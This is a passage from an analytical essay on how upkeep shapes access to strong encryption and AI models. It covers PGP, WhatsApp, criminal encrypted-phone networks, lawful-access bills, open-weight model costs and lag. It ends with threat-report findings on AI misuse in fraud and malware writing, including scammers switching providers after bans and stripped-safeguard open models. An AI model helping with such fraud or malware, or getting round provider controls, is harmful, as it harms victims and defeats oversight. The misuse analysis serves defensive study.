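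The government also tried to keep its access to domestic communications. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would put strong encryption into telephones while the government stored a copy of every chip's key. Industry and privacy groups objected, and in May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the design. Officials then spent several years unsuccessfully promoting similar schemes in which a third party would hold the keys. The Clinton administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted nearly all limits on retail products in September 1999.

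Export controls did little to stop people copying PGP, but they had more effect on companies. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus had to remove or weaken the encryption in products they sold abroad. Smaller firms often could not afford to make two versions, so their American customers got the weak one too. Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Congress that criminals and terrorists already had the strongest encryption while law-abiding people still lacked it in mass-market products. He was right about the products, but Whitten and Tygar's results suggest that most criminals did not have usable strong encryption either, because they would have had to run it themselves.

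So the controls may have delayed the spread of strong encryption by restraining the firms that could have done the upkeep for everyone. But they cannot explain the whole delay, since WhatsApp's encryption arrived more than 16 years after the limits ended.

### How the provider took over the work

Marlinspike came to blame the designers of the early tools, himself included. At a conference in 2024 he called it "software snobbery" to have expected everyone to run key servers and sign each other's keys. He advised developers: "You take on the complexity instead of making the user deal with it", according to Slashdot's *Signal Developer Explains Why Early Encrypted Messaging Tools Flopped*.

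His organisation, Open Whisper Systems, had by then done this on a very large scale. It wrote the Signal protocol, a set of rules by which messaging apps make, exchange and replace keys automatically, and spent about a year building it into WhatsApp, which had more than a billion monthly users. In April 2016 Marlinspike announced in *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016) that every message and call between up-to-date copies of WhatsApp had end-to-end encryption, on everything from iPhones to basic Nokias.

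| Task | PGP | WhatsApp since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Making keys | User | App, during set-up |
| Fetching other people's keys | User, from a key server or by email | App, from WhatsApp's server |
| Checking that keys are genuine | User | User, if they want to |
| Replacing keys | User, who must also tell everyone | App, continually |
| Updating the software | User | WhatsApp, which makes old versions expire |

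The automatic system also protects past messages better than PGP does. It keeps changing keys and discarding the old ones, so a thief who steals a phone's keys today cannot use them to read messages recorded last year. PGP's basic design does not support this property, called forward secrecy. WhatsApp also guards against the mistake that exposed the secret in Whitten and Tygar's test. Once the app detects that a contact's copy can encrypt, it will not send that contact an unencrypted message.

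The spread of strong encryption doesn't fit well with the strong claim, which says that low-capacity users settle for a mediocre tool because the best one is too demanding. A billion people got some of the best encryption available with almost no effort. Drones had already become easier to use because flying skill was built into the aircraft, but a cheap quadcopter was still much worse than a military drone. With encryption, once someone else did the upkeep, users didn't have to accept a worse tool to get one that was easy to use.

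Ease of use doesn't explain the billion users, though, because hardly any of them had chosen encryption. Meyer (2016), in *Why WhatsApp's Encryption Embrace Is a Landmark Event*, remarked that before Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, few "normal" people wanted heavy protection for their messages. They were on WhatsApp because it was cheap and their friends were there. Signal's own app uses the same protocol and is about as easy to use, yet it has far fewer users, so networks explain the numbers better than ease of use does. Moving the upkeep to the provider mattered because it let WhatsApp add encryption without driving anyone away, which would surely have been impossible if each user had needed to manage keys.

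Users still depend on the provider. WhatsApp's server distributes the public keys, so the company is well placed to impersonate Ana and Ben to each other. Two users can detect this by comparing a 60-digit code or scanning it from each other's phones, but the check is optional, and in 2016 the app warned of a changed code only if the user had turned that setting on. The company also writes the updates, holds the metadata and can close accounts, but it cannot read the messages as long as the app works as described.

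### Home-made tools and ordinary apps

In early 2007 al-Qaeda released a program called Mujahedeen Secrets, and in 2010 its English-language magazine *Inspire* published a four-page tutorial on it. Its encryption was sound because the developers had not written their own. According to Graham, the program was a wrapper around PGP and fully compatible with other versions. It made PGP easier to use, but users still had to manage their own keys.

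Rajib Karim, a British Airways worker in Newcastle, plotted against aircraft with the al-Qaeda cleric Anwar al-Awlaki. He encrypted each message with a home-made Excel macro, pasted the result into a password-protected Word document, compressed and encrypted that with another program, and uploaded it to a file-hosting site. British police called it the most sophisticated use of encryption they had seen in a terrorist case. But Karim had saved the spreadsheet with his codes and passwords on his computer, and the police could read his messages after several months' work. He had PGP installed but apparently never used it for these messages.

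Reda Hame, a French recruit whom Islamic State trained in Syria in 2015, was supposed to hide messages in an encrypted virtual disk and post it to file-sharing sites. He told his interrogators he had forgotten the passwords and the names of the sites.

Others simply used an app. Junaid Hussain, a British member of Islamic State, advised sympathisers through Surespot, an encrypted messenger. On the morning of a 2015 attack in Garland, Texas, he and one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages that the FBI could not read. A drone strike killed Hussain that August, reportedly after British agents had used the app to locate him, perhaps by sending him a link.

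These cases come mostly from trials, interrogations and press reports, so they over-represent people who got caught and leave out anyone who ran PGP correctly and kept quiet. Even so, they suggest that complicated home-made schemes mostly gave their users more ways to make mistakes. Graham concludes that security services should worry most about the software that "allows fewer user mistakes", whatever the quality of its encryption.

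Islamic State's supporters adopted Telegram in large numbers even though its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted. Users have to open a "secret chat" for that, and everything else is stored on servers the company controls. In an article carried by ICSVE, a centre that studies violent extremism, the researcher Jade Parker says that encryption in itself isn't what draws terrorists to the app, which combines public channels, groups and private messages. The Counter Extremism Project's *Terrorists On Telegram* likewise describes a mixture of propaganda, recruitment and fundraising, with secret plotting only "in limited cases". Here, a movement that wanted an audience cared more about reaching strangers than about having the best encryption.

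The Paris prosecutor said after the November 2015 attacks that investigators often came across Telegram and could not penetrate its encryption. That may be true of secret chats, but with ordinary chats the obstacle would have been the company's unwillingness to hand them over, which could change.

Islamic State's leaders seem to have understood the risk. MEMRI's *Article in ISIS Weekly Dissuades Jihadis From Using Telegram, WhatsApp and Skype* reports that the group's newspaper advised using well-established, well-trusted encryption schemes, preferably ones that jihadists had developed themselves. Few schemes can meet both criteria. Following the advice would avoid dependence on a provider, but people like Hame would again have to do the upkeep.

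### Phones sold to criminals

Organised criminals seemed to solve the upkeep problem by paying a specialist to handle it. EncroChat sold modified phones for around 1,000 euros each and charged 1,500 euros for a six-month subscription with round-the-clock support. The phones deleted messages automatically, and the helpdesk could wipe a handset remotely if police seized it. The first year therefore cost about 4,000 euros, while WhatsApp was free and PGP had been free for decades. EncroChat's customers had plenty of money, but many were low-capacity actors when it came to encryption.

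French gendarmes began investigating EncroChat in 2017 because they kept finding its phones in operations against gangs. They discovered that it ran on servers in France and eventually placed a "technical device" that got around the encryption, as described in *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) by Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. On 13 June 2020 the company realised that the authorities were inside its system and told all its users to throw their phones away at once (Eurojust 2020).

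Many of them moved to a rival, Sky ECC, which Belgian, French and Dutch police were soon reading too (Eurojust 2021, *New major interventions to block encrypted communications of criminal networks*). When police acted against Sky ECC in March 2021, demand jumped for a third service, ANOM. The FBI had set up ANOM, with help from Australian police, after shutting down an earlier supplier called Phantom Secure in 2018, and had run it from the beginning. Each ANOM phone sent a hidden copy of every message to a server whose contents the FBI received regularly. Criminals sold the phones to one another as "designed by criminals for criminals" (U.S. Attorney's Office, *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*).

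| Service | Users | Results |
|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | Over 60,000 | 6,558 arrests by June 2023 |
| Sky ECC | About 170,000, of whom police monitored about 70,000 | Over 1,200 convictions in Belgium within five years |
| ANOM | Over 12,000 devices | 800 arrests by June 2021 |

These figures aren't directly comparable, since EncroChat's cover three years and ANOM's stop on the day the FBI announced the operation. Some of the people arrested may never have owned one of the phones. Still, EncroChat led to roughly one arrest for every nine users. The figure for Belgian convictions comes from Belga News Agency's *Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases*, which also reports nearly 5,000 potential suspects. A provider's failure exposes years of past conversations as well as current ones, and old messages keep producing new cases. In April 2025 police in Europe and Türkiye arrested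 232 people with the help of data from Sky ECC and ANOM (CDE Almería's *Encrypted app reveals criminal networks across Europe*), and in July 2026 prosecutors from the western Balkans met in Paris to coordinate further Sky ECC investigations (Eurojust 2026).

WhatsApp's users also rely on a provider, but they are safer from this kind of operation. Police regarded nearly everyone on EncroChat as a suspect, so judges could approve intercepting the whole service. A court in a democracy is unlikely to approve reading a billion people's messages to catch a few thousand of them. Owning an EncroChat phone could also attract attention, while WhatsApp is too common for having it to be suspicious. Because the Signal protocol is open source, outside experts can check it for hidden copying of messages like ANOM's, although they would also need to inspect the finished app. EncroChat's customers had to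 rely on the seller's assurances.

Many customers bought another phone of the same kind after one service shut down. Police took down another such platform in September 2024 and arrested 51 people (Eurojust's *51 arrests in wide-scale operation to take down encrypted communication platform*). Some former EncroChat users presumably switched to Signal or learned PGP, and police know much less about them. The behavior of those who did not switch suggests that people who cannot do the upkeep will look for a new provider before they learn to do it themselves, even when relying on the last one badly harmed them.

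### Lawful access

Police in many countries want companies to be able to unscramble messages when a court orders it. They argue that a warrant has always let them search a house or tap a telephone, and that default encryption removes this power in cases such as Garland. In 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, said default encryption would let people "place themselves beyond the law". The head of Europol has since urged technology companies to help unlock messages.

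The evidence on upkeep weakens the common argument that such laws would be futile. Graham points out that the source code is public, foreign software is outside American law, and jihadist programmers can build their own apps. But the code was just as public when Karim saved his codes in a spreadsheet and Hame forgot his passwords. If WhatsApp gave police access, many low-capacity criminals would probably keep using it and others would make mistakes with the alternatives, though skilled and disciplined ones would escape.

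The objection that police access to messages would weaken everybody else's security holds up better. In 1997 nearly a dozen specialists, including Diffie and Blaze, concluded that systems with a spare key for the authorities are inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use. A store of keys to a billion people's messages would attract hostile intelligence services. Supporters can answer that companies already guard comparably valuable secrets, such as the codes that certify their software updates, but companies use those codes only a few times a month, under controlled conditions. An access system would have to answer police requests every day from many countries, some with governments that jail their critics. Michael Hayden, who once ran the National Security Agency, thinks America is safer with unbreakable end-to-end encryption.

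Police who cannot read messages in transit can still get them from either end of the conversation. They can seize an unlocked phone, exploit a flaw in its software or recruit one of the participants. The FBI reportedly paid close to a million dollars to get into a single iPhone after the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California. Exploiting software flaws also requires upkeep, because an update often closes the flaw and the agency has to buy another. The cost protects the public from mass surveillance, but it also prevents police from using the method in most ordinary investigations.

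Recent disputes have focused on providers. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its optional end-to-end encryption for cloud backups, after press reports that the government had secretly ordered it to provide access. Although Apple could not read backups encrypted this way, it controlled whether the feature was available.

Canadian senators approved Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, at second reading on 22 October 2026 and sent it to a committee. *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, sets out both sides. Canada's public safety department says that the bill does not require backdoors and that a provider may decline any demand that would create a "systemic vulnerability". A researcher at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital surveillance, says that AI-driven cyber threats have grown significantly since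 June and that communications systems should not be left with weaknesses. Much will depend on who decides which vulnerabilities are systemic. In September, European civil society groups called for pressure on Canada to drop the bill's surveillance requirements and blanket data retention (Kolaja and Maheshwari 2026, *Open letter from European civil society organisations on encryption and privacy threats*). Large technology companies were still trying to get the bill rewritten in mid-November, according to MobileSyrup's *Tech orgs push back on Canadian bill that weakens encryption* (2026).

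The main American proposal, the STOP CSAM Act, would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services and app stores that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly host abuse material or help the people who commit such crimes. Recklessness usually means ignoring a substantial risk one is aware of, which is easier to prove than knowledge. Supporters expect lawsuits to make companies change their practices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the act because it fears that companies will weaken encryption to avoid being sued (Mullin 2026, *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*). Senator Josh Hawley announced in July that he had got the measure into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The House version omits it, and as of 5 December 2026 Congress had not published the final text (*The STOP CSAM Act in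 US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* 2026). The act would apply to companies based anywhere in the world, but it would not affect copies of PGP already on people's computers.

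## What it takes to run an AI model

A company can run an AI model and maintain it for users, as WhatsApp does with encrypted messaging, or users can download a copy and maintain it themselves, as they had to with the encryption program PGP. But PGP ran on ordinary home computers, while the best open-weight models need as much memory as dozens of gaming computers combined.

### Three routes to a model

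The easiest way to use a model is through the developer's own service. The user types into a web page or connects a program to the developer's API, an interface through which software sends requests and gets replies. API users usually pay by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives a list price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs $4.40 per million.

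Open-weight models allow another route, because any firm with enough hardware can host them for paying customers. The host maintains the servers, and competition keeps hosts' prices close together. *GLM-5.3*, CloudPrice's price comparison for Z.ai's newer model, lists Fireworks, Novita and Together at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the same as Z.ai, and FriendliAI at a tenth less.

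Each host is a control point, but often a weak one, because a user banned by one host can get the same model from another. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese edition of the testing firm's comparison of open-weight models, lists 29 providers for GLM-5.3 and 19 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But open weights don't guarantee a choice of hosts, since the developer is the only provider listed for Tencent's Hy4 and for Mistral Large 4.

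A licence can also restrict who sells access to a model. GLM-5.3's licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze. Smaller hosts don't need a review.

Much of the recent growth in the use of open-weight models has come from people renting access to them from hosting companies. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that their share of the traffic through Vercel, a cloud company that passes requests on to many models, rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. Most of those requests go to hosting companies, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people run models themselves.

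The third route is to run the model on a computer at home or in the office. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the developer James O'Brien has published a guide to home machines that can do this, which cost from $2,000 to $46,000.

| | Developer's service | Open-weight model from a host | Open-weight model on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Free with limits, or payment by use | Payment by use, often much cheaper | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars up front, then electricity |
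| Skill | Almost none | Enough to open an account and connect a program to it | Little for a small model, a lot for a large one |
| Upkeep | Developer | Host maintains the servers, user maintains any connected programs | User |
| Control point | Developer can refuse, record or ban | Host can do the same, but the user may be able to switch | None in daily use, once the user has the files |

### How much memory a model needs

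Engineers call the numbers in a weights file parameters. To reply at a good speed, a computer has to hold all of them in the memory of its graphics cards, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The space they take up is easy to work out:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. Stored at 16 bits each, a common precision for training, 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB. At 4 bits each, they take up 16 GB. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB, so the 4-bit version fits and leaves room for the working memory that holds the conversation. A model ten times larger needs 160 GB at 4 bits, which would completely fill five of these cards. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller of Z.ai's two GLM-5.3 models, is about this size, with 321.3 billion parameters.

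Storing parameters at lower precision is called quantisation. Suppose the parameters in one part of a model lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, about 0.008 apart. With 4 bits there are only 16, about 0.13 apart, so rounding a parameter to the nearest value can change it by nearly 0.07. Quantisation tools reduce these errors by choosing a separate range for each small block of parameters. Many of the errors also cancel out, because each step of the calculation adds up thousands of terms. Models usually lose little quality at 8 bits and somewhat more at 4, and get much worse not far below 4.

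Published sizes for GLM-5.3 range from 743 to 753 billion parameters. Spheron, a company that rents out graphics cards, attributes the difference to people reading different pages. The page where Z.ai publishes the weights, which a user has to store, gives 753.3 billion. By the formula, storing them takes 753 GB at 8 bits, the precision of Z.ai's main version, or 377 GB at 4 bits.

Real installations need more memory than that. vLLM is a widely used program that runs models on servers, and its installation guide, *GLM-5.3*, calls for eight data-centre cards with 141 GB each, 1,128 GB in all. The model can take into account a million tokens of text at once, but using that full context requires eight cards with 180 GB each. One 4-bit version takes up about 465 GB instead of 377 because its makers left the more sensitive parts at 16 bits.

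O'Brien's $46,000 machine has four workstation cards with 96 GB each, or 384 GB in total. It runs a version of GLM-5.2 with 594 billion parameters at 80 tokens a second. GLM-5.2 has the same architecture as GLM-5.3, so this version has presumably been cut down by about a fifth. At 4 bits per parameter, the full model would leave almost no working memory.

Such a machine is hard to justify on cost. At $4.40 per million output tokens, $46,000 buys about 10.5 billion tokens from a host, and the machine would take more than four years to produce that many running non-stop at 80 tokens a second. Leaving out electricity makes owning look better than it is, while leaving out the host's charge for input tokens and the machine's ability to answer several requests at once makes it look worse. But hardly any individual would keep the machine busy day and night, so the buyer is mostly paying for privacy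 and for independence from suppliers.

The design of the leading models makes owning the hardware even less attractive. Most of them use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small share of the parameters, but all of the parameters have to be in memory. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters at a time. A host can spread the cost of the memory over thousands of customers, so the price of renting depends mostly on the number of parameters in use. A lone owner has to pay for all of the memory, so the total number of parameters matters most.

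Artificial Analysis gives a blended price of $0.18 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and uses 16 billion at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B uses all 27 billion of its parameters at once and costs $0.47. The Qwen model fits on a gaming card, but it costs over twice as much to rent as the DeepSeek model, which is twenty times its size and scores much higher on Artificial Analysis's tests. Someone running the DeepSeek model on their own hardware can save money by keeping part of it in ordinary computer memory, but it then runs much more slowly.

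### How far behind open-weight models are

Lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in the best closed models and its appearance in open-weight models or on cheap hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured the lag for a single high-end gaming card costing less than $2,500. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), it compared the best open models that fit on the card with the best earlier models of any kind, using two sets of exam-like questions, a combined index, and LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers. The open models matched scores that the best models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier.

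A version of Qwen3 in Epoch's data illustrates the method. Alibaba released this model, which has about 30 billion parameters, in late July 2025, and it scored 53 on the combined index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, nearly eight months earlier. The best closed model on the index by July 2025, Grok 4, scored 68, so the small model was still well behind the frontier.

Epoch warned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. This matters for the strong claim because a low-capacity user depends on the model's real performance, not its benchmark score.

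In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models of any size with the best closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January the open models had lagged by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Estimates for individual models are less certain. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch's error range for that score is 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap.

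Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, has the latest figures. He measured each open model's lag as the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had replaced it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

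| Source | Date | What it compares with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, on a combined index | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best open-weight model, on another combined index | 93 days |

Other estimates fall in or near this range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, gives two to five months in its autumn report, according to 凤凰网. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for some abilities, with about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven for cyber capabilities.

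The lag does not seem to be shrinking steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in the summer of 2026. A short lag also does not mean that people can do much with a model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as Anthropic's models. The remark about R1 must be an exaggeration, but it fits Epoch's warning about benchmarks. If Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are right, the most important recent change is that open models have become good enough for paid work, even though they are about as far behind as ever.

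All these figures compare open models with publicly available closed ones. Developers may reach the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

### Prices at a fixed level of performance

The price of a given level of performance has dropped quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model through a whole benchmark. This is better than comparing prices per token, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. The researchers then estimated how fast the cost fell for models with equal scores, using only models that no earlier one had beaten on both price and score. It fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science and mathematics tests, but they had too little data on software engineering to be sure of a fall there.

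Prices fell fastest for the best performance. On the science test, the price of scores in the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of scores in the lowest band fell by a factor of 1.7. A low-capacity actor who needs only a weak model therefore gains little from waiting, but one who needs a strong model may be able to afford it within a year or two.

The total cost of running the benchmarks nevertheless stayed flat or rose over the period, because people moved to larger models that write more. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's quality fell 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. But in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase for an open model. Someone who relies on a host is exposed to these price changes, while someone who owns a machine has already paid for it.

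### How tolerant self-run models are

Small models are now easy to start. According to NVIDIA, people with one of its gaming cards can use Ollama, a free program, by choosing a model from a menu and typing a message, with nothing to configure. NVIDIA has an interest in making this sound simple, but its description is fair for the first few minutes of use.

Large models need much more care. The vLLM guide for GLM-5.3 specifies minimum versions of two pieces of software and a long list of start-up options. Two of these options make the server separate the model's private reasoning and its requests to use other programs from its answer. Without them, the model may still chat well but fail at agent tasks, which require it to run programs and read the results.

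Settings also change how well a model works. GLM-5.3 has three levels of reasoning effort, and the server uses the highest if the user doesn't choose one or mistypes it. A user who does either loses only time and tokens. According to noze, another setting, which controls how the model handles its earlier reasoning, is off by default but should be turned on for conversations. Most people who download the model will probably never learn that this setting exists.

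The prompt's wording and layout also matter. Developers train each model on conversations in a particular format, with special markers between the user's turns and the model's. Software that uses a different format usually still gets an answer, but often a worse one.

A badly set-up model can fail as quietly as PGP did, because it still writes fluent text. A user who gets a poor answer cannot easily tell whether the model is weak, the 4-bit copy has lost too much precision, or a setting is wrong. Such a model scores well on availability because it rarely stops running, but the user may never notice the fault and so never try to fix it.

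Renting from a host avoids most of this work but doesn't remove the variation. Featherless' listing, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives a context length of 32,000 tokens, while SiliconFlow's *GLM-5.3* gives more than a million. Both hosts run the model at 8 bits and charge the same price. A long coding job that works on SiliconFlow could fail on Featherless, and the customer might blame the model.

Using a model as an agent also requires agent software. Z.ai's published test results for GLM-5.3 come from tests with a particular version of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program for its own models. GLM-5.3 may perform better or worse with a different program. Agent programs also change often, so a combination that works in September may need fixing in November.

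Even professionals find the upkeep hard. A survey for the Mozilla report asked 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models. The most common was high infrastructure or computing costs, named by 27 per cent, but 24 per cent named maintenance and updates, 23 per cent the complexity of deployment and 22 per cent a lack of specialised support. Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and people who had given up on them mainly blamed the work of operating them rather than the cost.

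Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate these difficulties. But the survey may overstate them for private users, who can restart the program and try again, whereas a business needs a service that works for every customer. The survey also doesn't separate developers who ran the models themselves from those who rented them.

### Weights do not wear out, but they fall behind

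A model's weights file doesn't wear out, as even a Kalashnikov eventually does. A copy on a computer that nobody updates will run as well in ten years as it does today, provided the hardware lasts, and the owner can copy the file to a new machine for free.

A rented model can become unavailable sooner than one you have a copy of. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that the price of some old models rose, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. Anyone with a copy and a suitable machine could keep running those models as before.

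However, a model whose weights are never updated falls further behind the newest models over time. It also has no information about events after its training unless the user connects it to a source of news. Whether these limitations matter depends on the task. A model that can translate a business letter today will still be able to translate one in 2036.

Keeping up is cheap for people who are content with small models. In October 2023 Mistral 7B scored 18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice graduate-level science questions, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In July 2025 EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent. Both models fit on one gaming graphics card, so the owner of a good card could have made this improvement by downloading a new file. Like a drone user, the owner replaces the tool instead of repairing it, but the new model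 is free.

At the top of the range, however, memory requirements have grown. Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open model of 2024, needs about 203 GB at 4 bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model now, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1,400 GB, or the memory of 44 RTX 5090 cards. Someone who built a machine for the 2024 model would have to buy nearly seven times as much memory to run the current one.

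Both kinds of owner also depend on developers continuing to publish weights. If developers stopped, existing copies would keep working, unlike a fleet of drones that loses its supplier, but they would slowly become outdated.

### Which models are both capable and easy to run

The models that are both very capable and very easy to use are run by someone other than the user. The best closed models rank first on both measures. Large open-weight models run by hosting companies come close. They are a few months behind, but they cost less and users can choose among suppliers.

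People who run a model on their own hardware still have to choose between capability and how easy the model is to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 score 46 and 32 on Artificial Analysis' main index, but they need a small server and someone who can maintain it. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 and fits on a gaming card with room to spare. It outscores several open models many times its size, including one with 501 billion parameters. A much smaller model can be enough for a narrow job. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal.

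Download figures suggest that people strongly prefer small models. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads and those with more than 100 billion for only 1 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese financial news article. These figures exaggerate the preference, because many of the smallest models are probably components of other software and not chatbots, and a single download by a hosting service can serve thousands of people.

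Small models may come to match any fixed level of ability that now requires a large one. Osman (2026) predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. At 4 bits per parameter, the card can hold at most 64 billion parameters, about a twelfth of GLM-5.2's total. Better compression alone therefore won't be enough, and for the prediction to come true, someone will have to train a much smaller model that is equally capable.

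Small models have caught up with much larger ones before. Epoch's data list an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A year later Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion, slightly outscored it on both GPQA Diamond and LMArena. Those benchmarks test short answers, and the skills for long agent tasks may be harder to fit into a small model. If Osman is right, though, people who already own the card will only have to download a model as capable as one that now takes a $46,000 machine to run at home.

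## Which AI models people use to do harm

Unlike a rifle buyer, a fraudster or hacker who wants a model's help has to choose between the most capable models and the least restricted ones. The developers who run the best models block some requests, keep records and close accounts. An open-weight model without its safeguards refuses very little and leaves no record with its developer, but the user has to run it or find someone who will. The most capable models also take the least work to use, so a low-capacity actor who chooses a weaker one probably does so because of restrictions or price rather than difficulty.

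### What the companies cannot see

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which look for abuse of their own services, ban the accounts responsible and publish some of the cases. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no company has a record of it, and investigators seldom find one on the victim's systems. The security firm Sophos (2026) documented one case in unusual detail because the attackers had left their development software on a device its staff could examine. Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any vendor can prove.

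Even when investigators can tell that an AI model was used, they may not know which one. In May 2026 Google described a criminal group that planned mass exploitation of a zero-day, a software flaw its maker does not yet know about. The attack code had textbook-style explanatory notes and an invented severity score, so Google's analysts were highly confident that an AI model had helped write it. They did not believe the model was Google's own Gemini, and they named no other.

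A hypothetical example shows how much uneven detection can distort the published record. Suppose providers catch one in five of the people who misuse their services, and investigators identify one in a hundred of those who misuse a self-run model. If 1,000 misusers are split evenly between the two, the public learns of 100 who used a service and 5 who ran their own model, so services account for 95 per cent of known cases. If only 200 of the 1,000 use a service, the figures are 40 and 8, and services still account for 83 per cent of known cases, even though four in five misusers run their own model.

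The threat reports are therefore good evidence of what people do with commercial models, but a very poor guide to how many people prefer them. Better evidence of preference comes from cases discovered in other ways, such as through malicious software found on victims' devices, products sold to criminals, and decoy servers.

### Fraud

The fraud cases OpenAI reports mostly involve organised groups using ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write scripts, impersonate people, translate and chat with victims. In August 2026 the company banned accounts connected to scams in Poipet, Cambodia, including romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

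A group that runs several kinds of fraud at once has money and staff, but it may have very little ability to write convincing messages in a dozen languages. ChatGPT gives it that ability without any upkeep. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), such groups were generally adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it.

The quality of the model may not matter much to the success of people who use AI to do harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam in which targeted social media advertisements appear to have been a key reason people responded. If so, a weaker model would have worked nearly as well, and the scammers probably used ChatGPT because it was convenient and familiar. OpenAI has an interest in playing down its model's contribution, but the finding is plausible because scammers have to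 reach many people before the wording of a message can make any difference.

These groups also don't stick to one supplier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of their work. An influence operation, probably Russian, returned after OpenAI had caught it once, and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be meant for another company's video model. A ban by one company may only move such users to another. OpenAI can see only the part of the work done in ChatGPT and has to guess at the rest.

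### Malware and intrusion

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Four-fifths had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program. The most common misuse was writing malicious software, which 560 accounts did. Only 54 used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had already broken into.

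Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding together the threat the person seemed to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. For some of these people, Claude seems to have taken over work that used to require training, as flight software did for drone pilots.

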